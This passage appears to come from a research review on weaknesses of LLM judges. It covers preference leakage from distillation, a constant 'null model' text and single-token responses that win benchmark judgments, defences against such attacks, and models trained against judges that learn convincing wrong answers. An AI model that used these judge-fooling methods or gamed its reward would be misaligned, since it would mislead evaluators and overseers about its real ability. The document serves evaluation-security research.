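The students had learned how ChatGPT's answers look. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the base model also did so 13% of the time, the most heavily trained student 81%, and a second response from ChatGPT 83%. The share of outputs that GPT-4 rated as authoritative in tone rose from 57% to 98%. Asked to compare two machine-learning algorithms, one student wrote an overview, a list of differences and a summary, just as ChatGPT had, but its answer was completely wrong.

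Some of the higher ratings were deserved, because the base models often failed to follow instructions while the students stayed on task. The ratings didn't cover coding prompts, which crowd workers couldn't check.

Style transfers more easily, probably because it is repeated more often. Thousands of training responses contain a list, but a particular fact may appear in only one. Imitation on a narrow task worked much better. After training on about 6,000 short factual questions and answers written by ChatGPT, the 7B model scored 22% on Natural Questions and the 13B model rose from 20% to 27%.

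### What later students learned

Training on a teacher's responses can largely override differences between base models. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, trained a classifier to tell which of two models had written a text. It was right 96.5% of the time for models built on Llama and Gemma. After both base models were trained on the same ChatGPT dialogues, accuracy fell to 59.8%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. In the reverse experiment, a classifier was right 98.9% of the time for two copies of one Qwen model that were trained on responses from different teachers.

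Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, could identify a student model's teacher even when the student had been trained on only 32 examples. They measured how much more probable each candidate teacher's responses were under the student than under its base model.

Rawat and colleagues' student models also improved at maths, which few people would have expected from so little data after Gudibande and colleagues' results. Qwen2.5-3B's score on MATH500 rose from 39.8% to 53.4% after training on 1,000 responses from GPT-OSS-120B that included its reasoning. Rawat and colleagues kept only the 19 of 24 students that improved on both maths tests, so the published results somewhat overstate the overall gains. Four of the five students they dropped were Llama models trained on the two teachers that write out long reasoning.

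The two studies can be reconciled. Training on maths to do better at maths is narrow imitation, which also worked in 2023, and the later base models were probably much stronger. A student model can also learn a reusable method from a full solution, while it mostly learns a single fact from a factual answer. Gudibande and colleagues were right about broad imitation with the models of the time, but "false promise" is too strong for distillation today.

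### Preference leakage

If a student can acquire both skill and style from its teacher, a high score from a related judge is hard to interpret. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, study the case in which the judge is related to the model that wrote the training data. They define *preference leakage* as the inflation of a student's score because of that relationship. In symbols, for the student's outputs y, it occurs when

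E[S_J(y)] > E[S_K(y)],

where S is the score a judge gives, J is a judge related to the teacher, and K is an unrelated judge that is equally good at assessing quality. E means the average over prompts and outputs.

The judge and the teacher can be related in three ways:

- They are the same model.
- One inherits from the other, through further training or through training on its outputs.
- They belong to the same model family.

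For the main experiment, Li and colleagues used GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B as teachers and gave them the same 30,000 prompts. They trained a separate copy of Mistral-7B on each teacher's responses, and did the same with Qwen-2.5-14B. They used the base versions of both models, which had no instruction training, to limit the influence of earlier teachers. The three teachers then judged pairs of students by their answers to the questions from Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0.

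The *preference leakage score* measures how much two students gain from being judged by their own teachers:

score = ½ · [(a_own − a_mean)/a_mean + (b_own − b_mean)/b_mean].

Here a_own is student A's win rate when its own teacher is the judge, and a_mean is the average of its win rates under the two teachers. The b values are the same quantities for student B.

Suppose student A wins 60% of comparisons when its own teacher judges and 45% when B's teacher does, while student B wins 55% when its own teacher judges and 40% when A's does. A's average is 52.5%, so its relative gain is 7.5/52.5, or 14.3%. B's average is 47.5%, so its relative gain is 7.5/47.5, or 15.8%. The score is the mean of the two gains, about 15%. Each student's win rate also changes by 15 percentage points when the judge changes. The score roughly equals this change whenever there are no ties and the students are about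 equally strong.

The table shows the scores for each pair of teachers, including pairs with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Li and colleagues added later.

| Teachers, also used as judges | Mistral-7B, Arena-Hard | Mistral-7B, AlpacaEval 2.0 | Qwen-2.5-14B, Arena-Hard | Qwen-2.5-14B, AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 28.7% | 18.4% | 37.1% | 18.6% |
| Llama and Gemini | 13.1% | 19.8% | 25.4% | 18.4% |
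| Gemini and Claude | 16.5% | 7.1% | 18.5% | 11.1% |
| GPT-4o and Claude | 12.2% | 8.6% | 13.0% | 10.4% |
| GPT-4o and Llama | −1.5% | 1.4% | 1.0% | 2.3% |
| Llama and Claude | −4.4% | −2.6% | 0.0% | 1.7% |

Leakage on this scale can determine which model wins. On AlpacaEval 2.0, each judge preferred its own student. GPT-4o chose its Mistral student over Gemini's in 55.1% of comparisons, but Gemini chose GPT-4o's student in only 36.8%.

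A score near zero could mean that neither judge is biased, or that both like the same style and overrate the same student equally. A shared preference may explain why GPT-4o and Llama show so little leakage as a pair, although Li and colleagues didn't test this. The exact figures also depend on the judge's instructions. Rewording the instructions raised the 28.7% in the table to 38.7%.

### Closeness, size and training data

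Leakage was smaller when the judge and teacher were less closely related. With Mistral students and GPT-4o and Gemini as teachers, leakage averaged 23.6% over the two benchmarks when each teacher was also the judge. It fell to 8.9% with closely related judges from the same families (GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro) and to 2.8% with older ones (GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro).

An extra generation of copying made little difference. Li and colleagues trained new Mistral models on responses written by the Mistral students. These new models were never trained on the original teachers' outputs, but the score was still 19.3%, or 22.3% when the second round used different prompts.

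Smaller students generally had higher scores. For Llama 3, the average fell from 26.8% for the 1B model to 23.4% for the 8B model. The trend was less regular for Qwen 2.5, where the 3B model had the highest score, 35.4%, and the 0.5B model had 31.1%. Li and colleagues suggest that small models can learn little beyond features that recur constantly, such as formatting.

Most developers don't train on a single teacher's responses, so the researchers replaced part of the training set with human-written responses or responses from various other models, leaving 10% to 70% from the original teacher. The score rose with the teacher's share, and they found no threshold below which leakage disappeared.

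The training method mattered more. When the teacher only chose the better of two existing responses and the student learned from those choices, the score fell from 23.6% to 5.2%. When the student was not trained but had four of the teacher's responses as examples in its prompt, the score was −2.7%. Most of the leakage therefore seems to come from training on text the teacher wrote, which fits the idea that the student copies the surface features of that text.

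The judges apparently didn't need to recognise their students. When asked whether a response came from a student of theirs, they were right 41% to 53% of the time, about as often as by guessing. The responses did differ detectably, since a small classifier trained for the purpose could tell which of the three students had written a response 82.4% of the time.

### Skill, popular style or a related judge's taste

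A student's score can rise after imitation for three reasons. It may have acquired real skill, it may have acquired a style that people like too, or it may have acquired a style that only the related judge likes. An experiment can separate these by testing the same student before and after training, with four kinds of measurement:

| Reason for the rise | Related judge | Unrelated judge | Blind human votes | New questions with an answer key |
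|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real skill | Up | Up | Up | Up |
| Style that people also like | Up | Probably up | Up | Flat |
| Style that only the related judge likes | Up | Flat | Flat | Flat |

The questions with known answers have to test the skill being studied, since a history test can't measure an improvement in maths. Training a second student model on human-written responses to the same prompts would show how much of the rise in score comes from learning to follow instructions.

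Gudibande and colleagues' results fit the second row, because people and GPT-4 both rated the students highly while scores on questions with answer keys stayed flat or fell. Rawat and colleagues' maths results are evidence of real skill. Li and colleagues' main experiment points to the third row for the pairs with large scores, because two judges disagreed about the same outputs, each favouring its own student. The experiment can't show how much skill the students gained, because it compares them only with each other.

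Because disagreement between judges also doesn't show which judge is wrong, Li and colleagues had three people compare the Mistral students' responses to 100 AlpacaEval questions. Relative to their majority vote, Gemini favoured its own student the most and Llama favoured its own the least.

They also collected existing comparisons, labelled by people, in which one response came from a GPT-4 student such as Vicuna or Alpaca. The judge disagreed with people in the student's favour more often than against it, and the two error rates differed by 17.8 percentage points. This would be much stronger evidence if an unrelated judge had rated the same pairs, because the gap could partly come from something such as a general preference for long answers.

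Rewriting the outputs tests more directly whether style causes the leakage. Li and colleagues had a small Qwen model remove distinctive style from the responses while keeping their meaning. For GPT-4o and Gemini, this lowered the leakage score from 17.5% to 9.0%. Removing formatting instead lowered it to 9.8%, and changing individual words lowered it to 11.2%. The reductions were smaller for Llama and Gemini, from 18.8% to 14.6% when style was removed and to 14.5% when formatting was removed.

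The remaining leakage could come from differences in content or from style that survived the rewriting. Sun and colleagues had a language model paraphrase texts from five chat models, and a classifier could still identify which model wrote the original 91.4% of the time.

Paraphrasing did not work as a practical remedy. In the human-labelled comparisons, it changed the gap from 17.8 points to 18.7. Warning the judge against bias gave a gap of 18.3, asking it to reason step by step gave 15.6, and correcting every verdict by the same amount gave 20.7. The only large improvement, to 7.3, came from estimating the bias separately for each kind of comparison, using a further set of similar examples. This is hard to do for an evaluator who doesn't know which models were trained to copy the judge's output.

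Li and colleagues also looked for leakage on a real leaderboard. Three Vicuna models ranked an average of 1.33 places higher on AlpacaEval 2.0, which uses a GPT-4 judge, than on Arena. A shift of about one place across three models is too little to support their conclusion that the impact of leakage is substantial.

### Fingerprints and resemblance

Developers seldom publish all their training data, so an evaluator often has to infer from models' outputs which one was trained on another's. Sun and colleagues used a classifier to identify which of five chat models from 2024 had written a text. It was right 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. It was still right 88.9% of the time when the words were in random order, so word choice alone is usually enough to identify a model. ChatGPT often used "certainly" and "such as", while Claude more often used "based on". With all the words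 blanked out and only the formatting left, the classifier was right 73.1% of the time.

The same models can also give very similar answers. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) collected 50 responses from each of 25 models to open-ended prompts. When asked for a metaphor about time, most of the models repeatedly used "time is a river", and a smaller group of responses were about weaving. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both began a product description with "Elevate your iPhone with our".

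To measure this, Jiang and colleagues converted responses into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and compared the lists. The average similarity between different models' responses to the same prompt was 0.71 to 0.82. Responses to unrelated prompts scored 0.1 to 0.2, but that is a weak baseline, since any two answers about time will have something in common. A better baseline would be the similarity between different people's answers to the same prompt.

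These findings are compatible, because two models can choose the same metaphor and still differ in how often they write "certainly". Resemblance alone is poor evidence of copying. Jiang and colleagues mention shared training data and contamination with synthetic text as possible causes, and leave the question open. When Sun and colleagues left Grok out of the training data for their classifier, the classifier attributed 82.8% of Grok's texts to ChatGPT. It had to choose one of the models it was trained on, so this shows only that ChatGPT was the closest match.

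One better method, used by Rawat and colleagues, compares the suspected student with an earlier version of the same model to show what changed in training. It correctly identified DeepSeek-R1, out of ten candidates, as the teacher of seven released models. But accuracy fell to zero when the researchers hid R1's reasoning and used only its final answers. This is a serious limitation because many companies hide their models' full reasoning.

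*Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for identifying a student model's teacher from current outputs alone. The method counts sequences of grammatical categories, such as adjective–noun–verb, and checks whether the student is closer to one candidate teacher than the other candidate teachers are. It correctly traced 12 models to R1, even though other developers had trained them further after the original distillation. For ten of the 12, that later training included no new R1 responses. The method also correctly found no link to R1 in the two base models. All 12 models had the same teacher, so the result may not hold for teachers with a less distinctive style.

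A teacher's owner can also add a *watermark* in advance, a hidden statistical pattern in the teacher's choice of words. In *WoE Wrote It?* (2026), a Llama model trained on watermarked text reproduced the pattern. A detector flagged 79% to 81% of the student's texts, compared with about 1% of texts from students trained on unwatermarked text from the same teachers.

### Accusations of copying

Some developers disclose which models' outputs they trained on. OLMo 2, for example, was trained on responses from GPT-4o, so an evaluator can avoid using GPT-4o to judge it. Other cases are disputed, partly because OpenAI and Anthropic prohibit customers from using their models' outputs to train competing models.

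In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using Claude's responses to train their own models. It counted over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (Rowe, 2026, *Anthropic Alleges DeepSeek, MiniMax Trained Models With Claude*). In June Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba's Qwen lab had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*). OpenAI made a similar accusation against Moonshot in September (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

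Those volumes are hundreds of times the 30,000 responses that produced clear leakage in Li and colleagues' experiment. But account records show only that someone queried Claude, not which released model trained on the replies or whether its benchmark scores rose as a result. Copying can also be missing from these records, since a developer can buy conversations from third parties. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) describes this route as harder to stop.

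Alibaba had not responded to a request for comment when the Chinese state newspaper Global Times covered the June accusation. In that article, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* by Chen and Zhang (2026), the industry expert Tian Feng attributes the claims to anxiety about losing technological dominance and points out that distillation is common across the industry. Tian questions Anthropic's motives but doesn't deny that the exchanges took place.

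Rawat and colleagues' method ranked R1 as the most likely teacher of Alibaba's QwQ-32B, which came out two months after R1. It ranked OpenAI's o1 and an earlier QwQ model among the most likely teachers of R1. They call these results preliminary because the candidate teachers may have learned from one another. One of the researchers works at OpenAI, which also helped fund the work, so the finding about o1 needs independent confirmation. If R1 did learn from o1, and QwQ-32B from R1, an OpenAI judge could be related to QwQ-32B through two generations of copying. Li and colleagues' Mistral experiment suggests that much of the leakage could survive the second generation.

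## Responses written for the judge instead of the question

In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2025) tested a *null model*, a program that ignores the prompt and always returns the same text. When that text was written to confuse the judge, the null model matched or beat the best real models' headline scores on three popular benchmarks.

### The null model

The researchers first wrote a text by hand for each benchmark, then improved it with an automated search that used the judge's verdicts. The judge was a version of GPT-4 Turbo for every benchmark. The last column gives the best verified score before October 2024.

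| Benchmark | Handwritten text | After the search | Best verified model |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled win rate | 76.8% | 86.5% | 57.5% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, ordinary win rate | 59.5% | 76.9% | 51.3% |
| Arena-Hard, win rate | 67.2% | 83.0% | 82.6% |
| MT-Bench, mark out of 10 | 7.75 | 9.55 | 8.96 |

The Arena-Hard result is effectively a tie, since the margin of error is more than a point either way. On AlpacaEval's ordinary win rate, an unverified entry scored 77.6%, slightly ahead of the null model. The length correction raised the null model's score by almost ten points because its text was short.

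Zheng and colleagues assumed that a cheat could not see the benchmark's prompts or the judge's parameters, but knew which model was the judge, could query it, and had the published template into which the benchmark inserts outputs. They searched for a text that would win using at most ten prompts, all from a separate public collection. A single text found this way won most comparisons across AlpacaEval's 805 prompts, so keeping those prompts secret would not have prevented the cheating.

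The null model's text worked because a judge receives the benchmark's instructions, the user's prompt, both outputs and the request for a verdict as one stream of text. Only the layout indicates where each part ends. The null model's text imitated that layout, so the judge failed to distinguish it from the benchmark's own text and no longer compared the two real outputs. Randomising the order of the outputs did not prevent this, because the text was built to win whether it came first or second.

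The researchers also tried texts containing self-praise, claims to meet every criterion or orders to the judge to choose them, but these won less than 1% of comparisons. GPT-4 Turbo could recognize that such texts didn't answer the prompt, as long as it could identify which text to grade.

The handwritten text was much less effective against two Llama 3 judges, with a length-controlled win rate of 2.9% for the 8B model and 0.4% for the 70B model. Zheng and colleagues suggest that these models follow instructions less well, so false instructions mislead them less easily. But a longer search raised the length-controlled win rate to about 95% with both judges. On ordinary outputs, the 70B model had agreed with the majority of human raters 68.8% of the time, compared with 69.2% for GPT-4 and 65.7% for a single person. Such agreement is therefore poor evidence that a judge can resist outputs written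 to fool it.

The experiment shows that a model can get a top score on these benchmarks with no useful content. Deutsch and colleagues had argued that developers can raise a reference-free score by searching for outputs the scorer rates highly, and this is about as extreme a case as possible. The experiment is not evidence that any ranked model got its place this way. The null model's output file contains the same strange text 805 times, which anyone who opened it would notice and a short program could detect.

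Someone trying to cheat could be less obvious by attaching the text to real answers. When Zheng and colleagues did this with GPT-3.5's ordinary answers, win rates with the Llama judges rose above 90%. A check for duplicates would miss this because each output contains a real answer, though a human reader would still notice the attached text. The researchers warn that a language model could write subtler versions, but they did not test any.

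### Blank spaces, colons and "Solution"

Some judges accept responses that contain no answer. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, discovered this when a model they were training stopped solving problems and began to produce only short openings such as "Thought process:". Its judge, Qwen2.5-72B, kept marking them correct. The researchers then tried ten such responses on five sets of questions. Four were a blank space or a punctuation mark, and six were openings such as "Solution", some in other languages.

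The judges had the correct answer in their prompt and only had to check whether a colon matched it. These tests therefore weren't reference-free, and a missing reference can't explain the failures.

| Judge | Average false-positive rate | Highest rate for one response on one set |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
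| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |

If a program never answers correctly, its benchmark score is the judge's false-positive rate. A program that replied "Solution" to every question from the AIME, a hard school mathematics competition, would score 90.9% with Qwen2.5-72B as the judge and 0.5% with o1.

How often a judge accepted such responses also varied widely between question sets, so checking a judge on one kind of question is not enough. Claude Sonnet 4 accepted a blank space on 57.7% of problems from MATH, a set of competition problems, but on none from a set of general-knowledge questions. o1 accepted almost no such responses on the AIME problems and the most on primary-school arithmetic.

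Larger judges weren't reliably harder to fool. Among Qwen2.5 models, the 0.5B model had the lowest false-positive rate, but it barely agreed with human graders on ordinary answers. The rate rose at 1.5B and 3B, fell at 7B and 14B, and rose again at 32B and 72B.

### Retraining the judge

Zhao and colleagues fixed most of this by training a judge on examples of empty answers. They took 20,000 questions from an existing set of 160,000 graded responses, had GPT-4o-mini write a solution to each, and kept only the first sentence, which typically stated what "we need to find" without solving anything. They labelled these sentences incorrect, added them to the original 160,000 responses, and trained Qwen2.5-7B on the combined set. The new judge, Master-RM-7B, had an average false-positive rate of 0.1% and a maximum of 2.9%.

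Most of that improvement came from ordinary training in grading. For an earlier judge, training the same Qwen model on only the original 160,000 examples had already lowered the average rate from 12.6% to 1.1%. The added examples mattered more in the worst case, where they lowered the rate from 11.5% to 2.9%.

The retrained judge didn't become too strict. Its chance-corrected agreement with human graders was 0.90 (1 is perfect), compared with 0.91 for the earlier judge and 0.80 for the original Qwen model. But the ten test responses were closely related to the training examples. The researchers did not test the judge on the kind of text the null model produces, and a judge that rejects empty answers may still accept wrong answers that look like real solutions.

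Training a judge on ordinary grading can also make it easier to fool, even as its accuracy improves. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, compared a small DeepSeek model with a version that other researchers had trained to check maths answers. The trained version was more accurate on ordinary answers, at 97.9% against 93.3%, but it accepted a single opening brace as a correct answer on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the original.

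### Filters, warnings and hidden instructions

Keeping the judge's exact instructions secret did little to stop the null model when Zheng and colleagues tested this defence with Llama 3 8B. They searched for a text using four reworded versions of AlpacaEval's form, then tried it on the real form. Its length-controlled win rate was 92.1%, about three points lower than when the search used the real form.

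Scrambled text is usually hard to predict, so a filter that blocks text with high perplexity was also tested. Its limit was the highest perplexity among GPT-4 Turbo's own answers, to avoid blocking honest outputs, and the handwritten null-model text scored below it.

A stricter filter catches more attacks but also blocks more honest answers. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)*, measured both effects for eight defences, using judges of machine translation. An attack counted as successful if it raised the score of a deliberately poor translation by more than any real change in quality could explain. The table shows six of the defences.

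| Defence | Attacks that still succeeded | Normal judging preserved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | – |
| Breaking words into unusual pieces | 17% | 30% |
| Perplexity filter on short passages | 22% | 40% |
| Perplexity filter on the whole text | 28% | 43% |
| Second language model that looks for attacks | 27% | 67% |
| Special marks around the response | 61% | 93% |
| Added warning to the judge | 62% | 93% |

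For the filters and the second model, the last column is the share of harmless responses that got through. For the others, it measures how little the judge's usual scores changed. Warnings and special marks barely changed those scores, but they didn't help. The second model offered the best compromise, but it blocked a third of the harmless responses, which is far too many for a leaderboard that rejects entries automatically. It would be more useful for choosing which outputs a person should read.

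The wording of the judge's instructions also made a large difference. Under one attack, Mistral-7B failed to prefer the good translation in 37.5% of comparisons with a simple prompt and in 96.3% with Arena-Hard's prompt. Li and colleagues reduced the rate to 14.2% by replacing parts of the Arena-Hard prompt one at a time. They tested only attacks that the judge's operator already knew about, and did not test attackers who know the defence and adapt to it.

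Making judges reason more had mixed effects on how often they accepted empty answers. When Zhao and colleagues had each judge reason step by step five times and took the majority verdict, Qwen2.5-72B's average false-positive rate fell from 66.8% to 50.9%, but Qwen2.5-7B's rose from 12.6% to 40.4%.

Removing the question from the judge's prompt worked much better for maths. On the MATH problems, Qwen2.5-72B's rate dropped from 78.7% to 2.8%. A plausible explanation is that a judge that sees the question sometimes checks whether the reference answer solves the problem and overlooks the response. On general reasoning questions, the rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%. This remedy can't be used for reference-free evaluation, because without the question or a reference the judge would have nothing to compare the response with.

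### AlpacaEval's response and newer judges

In October 2024 one of the researchers submitted the null model to the AlpacaEval leaderboard through the public request *Add NullModel to AlpacaEval* (xszheng2020, 2024). The maintainer replied that he would normally refuse such an entry, but that it had "some value to tell people about potential issues". He accepted it on the condition that its name included the word "adversarial" and that the constant text was easy to find.

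The label keeps readers from mistaking this entry for a good model, but it doesn't make the judge harder to fool. A copy of AlpacaEval's *Leaderboard* page names the same GPT-4 Turbo version that the null model beat, so the operators don't seem to have fixed this weakness. The documentation reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *alpaca_eval* warns users not to substitute the benchmark for human evaluation in high-stakes decisions, such as whether to release a model.

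It is unclear whether the null model would still win with a current frontier model as the judge, because tests of newer judges have used other texts. Li and colleagues found that attacks raised the marks GPT-5 gave in 83% of cases, compared with 71% for GPT-4o. The average rise for GPT-5 was only about 1.2 points out of ten, after adjusting for changes in the text's quality. Ordinary variation in the marks probably inflates the 83%, since any rise counted as a success. The open model gpt-oss-120B did worse, with an average rise of 2.6 points, and one kind of attack raised its marks by 8.6 points.

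Lyu and colleagues ran the closest test on judges released in 2026. They tried 14 texts, including symbols, gibberish and false claims of correctness, on 471 maths problems, and the judges again had the right answer. Qwen3.8-27B accepted one text on 1.5% of problems, another on 0.4% and the other 12 on none. Qwen3.6-35B was almost as strict with 13 of the texts but accepted a single opening brace on 84.7% of problems. A summary that gave only its average over all 14 texts, about 6%, would hide that a program could score 84.7% by printing one brace for every problem.

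## Training and selection against a judge: convincing wrong answers

The null model's text came from a deliberate search for a weakness in the judge. A developer who simply keeps whatever a judge scores highest can end up exploiting its mistakes too. Suppose a model gets a programming problem wrong every time, and the judge accepts 45% of wrong programs. If the judge's mistakes are independent, the chance that it accepts at least one of k wrong programs is

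1 − (1 − 0.45)^k.

This is 45% for one program, 91% for four and over 99.9% for 16.

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, measured this on LiveCodeBench. Qwen3-1.7B wrote 16 programs for each of 120 problems and judged them without a reference solution or the unit tests. With one program per problem, the share of programs the judge approved was 20 percentage points higher than the share that passed the tests. When the judge picked the best of 16 (*best-of-N selection*), the gap grew to 59 points. The judge approved about 88% of the chosen programs, but the share that passed the tests rose only from 27% to 29%.

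Automatic optimisers can do the same over many rounds. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes one that raised its score from 23.1% to 80.0% by imitating wording that the judge favoured. The optimiser's earlier attempts had given no sign of this weakness.

### Self-play on school maths

Zhou's main experiment trained a model on its own verdicts, a form of *self-play*. The model was Qwen3-4B, and the questions came from GSM8K, a set of primary-school maths problems. In each round, the model wrote four answers to each of 128 questions, then judged each answer without a reference. Zhou paired an accepted answer with a rejected one to the same question and trained the model to make the accepted one more likely. For a *held-out check*, which neither the model nor the judge could see, Zhou used the answer key to grade the model's answers to 1,319 other questions.

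Averaged across three runs, the judge's pass rate rose from 72% to 94% over two rounds, while accuracy went from 20.9% to 20.2%.

The judge's initial error rates suggest why. It accepted 96% of correct answers but also 65% of wrong ones. Since only a fifth of the answers were correct, about 72% of those it accepted and nearly all of those it rejected were wrong. Many training pairs therefore probably matched a convincing wrong answer with an unconvincing one. Such pairs can teach a model to be more persuasive but not to do arithmetic.

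Zhou also had the original, untrained judge score the new answers to 128 of the test questions. There were about as many wrong answers as before, but the judge accepted 89% of them, up from 65%. The wrong answers it accepted were neatly set out and shorter on average than before, so padding doesn't explain the change.

In a control experiment, the answer key replaced the judge as the source of reward. The judge's pass rate then stayed level and accuracy rose by 3 points, so training on the judge's verdicts had inflated the pass rate. But this model had little to gain even from perfect feedback, so the judge's errors don't fully explain why accuracy stayed flat when the judge supplied the reward.

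When Zhou repeated the experiment with Gemma-3-12B, the pass rate rose by 16 to 21 points in three of five runs and did not rise in the other two.

### The gap between pass rate and accuracy

If a model has accuracy a, its pass rate is p = a·T + (1 − a)·F, where T and F are the judge's true-positive and false-positive rates. Subtracting a from both sides gives the gap between pass rate and accuracy:

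p − a = (1 − a)·F − a·(1 − T).

The first term counts the wrong answers the judge accepts. The second counts the correct answers it rejects, where 1 − T is the judge's false-negative rate. At the start of self-play, a was 0.209, F was 0.651 and 1 − T was 0.036. The formula gives 0.515 − 0.008 = 0.507, which matches the measured gap of 0.716 − 0.209.

The gap is largest when the judge accepts everything. Then F = T = 1 and the gap is 1 − a, the share of answers that are wrong. For Qwen3-4B this maximum was 0.791, and the gap reached 0.735 in self-play.

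Qwen3-4B can solve about 93% of these problems when it reasons through them, which would leave little room for a gap. Zhou therefore turned off its reasoning mode and asked for only a final answer and brief working in a fixed format. This lowered accuracy without changing the questions or the judge. The 74-point gap was thus measured on a deliberately weakened model, and it shrank when Zhou lifted these restrictions.

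| Setting | Starting accuracy | Largest possible gap | Gap after self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning suppressed | 20.9% | 79.1 points | 73.5 points |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning suppressed | 32.0% | 68.0 points | 62.0 points |
| Qwen3-4B with reasoning, variant of GSM8K | 83.6% | 16.4 points | 8.6 points |
| Qwen3-4B, TruthfulQA | 89.3% | 10.7 points | −4.1 points |

TruthfulQA's questions are about popular misconceptions. The negative gap there means the judge rejected more correct answers than it accepted wrong ones. The gap in the third row is small because there were few wrong answers, though the judge still accepted 54% of them.

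Some tasks are hard enough to leave a large gap even when the model isn't handicapped. Qwen3-1.7B solved only about 30% of the LiveCodeBench problems even when it reasoned freely. A lenient judge can therefore do the most damage on hard benchmarks.

Zhou calls the ceiling a falsifiable bound. But if a is the model's current accuracy, the bound only means that a pass rate can't exceed 100%. It is a testable prediction if a is the model's accuracy before training, but it then depends on the assumption that training doesn't make the model less accurate.

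Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base on GSM8K and let it show its working. The reward was the probability that the same model, acting as judge, would answer "Yes" to "Is the answer correct?". Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost exactly as it did when they trained with the answer key. But when they kept training, accuracy fell sharply while the reward continued to rise, and the answers filled up with phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer".

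Training a model on its own verdicts can still help for a while. In *RLSR* (2025), Qwen 2.5 7B improved by 8% on a set of integration problems after training on verdicts from its original version, then levelled off. It is hard to know when to stop training because the judge's score doesn't show that a collapse is coming. Rentschler and Roberts largely prevented the collapse by showing the judge the correct answers to 1% of the training questions.

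Training the judge along with the writer can also make the judge too lenient. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) describes an "always-yes collapse", in which a model that writes and judges its own responses drifts towards approving nearly all of them.

### Other judges and panels

The answers from self-play also fooled judges not used in training. Zhou had several models judge the answers from one run. The last row shows the results for a panel that accepts an answer only if all three members accept it.

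| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before self-play | After self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the model's own judge | 65.1% | 90.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 58.5% | 83.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.9% | 76.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76.4% | 91.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0% | 56.8% |
| Panel of Qwen3-4B, Gemma and Llama | 43.8% | 55.2% |

The panel still passed 55% of the wrong answers, little better than Llama alone, and the average over three runs was higher, at 65%. If its members' mistakes had been independent, it would have passed 47% (0.906 × 0.918 × 0.568), so shared mistakes added only about 8 points. The panel failed mainly because two of its members each accepted more than 90% of the wrong answers. Shared mistakes mattered more before self-play, when the judges were stricter. At that stage, the panel passed 44% of the wrong answers, whereas independent judges would have passed 24%.

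Zhou also used the panel's verdict as the training reward. The share of wrong answers that all three judges accepted rose from 41% to 73%, with no change in accuracy. Qwen3-14B, which wasn't on the panel, accepted 56% of the wrong answers before training and 85% after.

Zhou argues that no ordinary panel can avoid this. Let s stand for how plausible a wrong answer looks, and let q_i(s) be the chance that judge i accepts it. The share of wrong answers that a unanimous panel accepts is then

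E[q₁(s)·q₂(s)·q₃(s)] ≥ E[q₁(s)]·E[q₂(s)]·E[q₃(s)],

where E is the average over wrong answers. The right-hand side is what judges with unrelated mistakes would accept.

Suppose half of the wrong answers look plausible and half look clumsy, and each of three judges accepts 90% of the plausible ones and 10% of the clumsy ones. Each judge then accepts half of the wrong answers overall. If the judges' mistakes were unrelated, all three would accept 12.5% of the wrong answers. Instead, all three accept 36.5%, because they tend to accept the same ones. If training makes every wrong answer look plausible, all three judges accept 73% of them, and a majority vote accepts 97%.

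The argument depends on four assumptions:

- All the judges respond to the same signal of plausibility.
- No judge becomes less likely to accept an answer as that signal rises.
- Once the signal is fixed, the judges' verdicts are independent.
- An extra vote to accept never causes the panel to reject.

The argument depends mostly on its first two assumptions. The third isn't critical, since any further tendency to agree would make the panel worse. If one judge penalizes the confident tone that another rewards, an answer can't easily score well with both. A judge that checks an answer by running it doesn't rely on plausibility at all. The argument doesn't establish how far training can shift the signal, and Llama still rejected 43% of the wrong answers after self-play. So the argument explains why panels of similar judges fail together, but it doesn't prove that every panel will.

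Other studies do suggest that judges from different companies make many of the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide how pairs of sentences were logically related. Nobody had optimised anything against these judges. The number of independent votes that a panel of k judges is worth is estimated as

k / (1 + (k − 1)·φ),

where φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. With k = 9 and φ = 0.391, it is 2.18. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent judges would be expected to do this less than once. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and the best single judge 71.8%.

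Rentschler and Roberts also tried averaging the rewards from four different models. The reward rose more smoothly, but accuracy eventually collapsed in the same way.

### Commit-first judging

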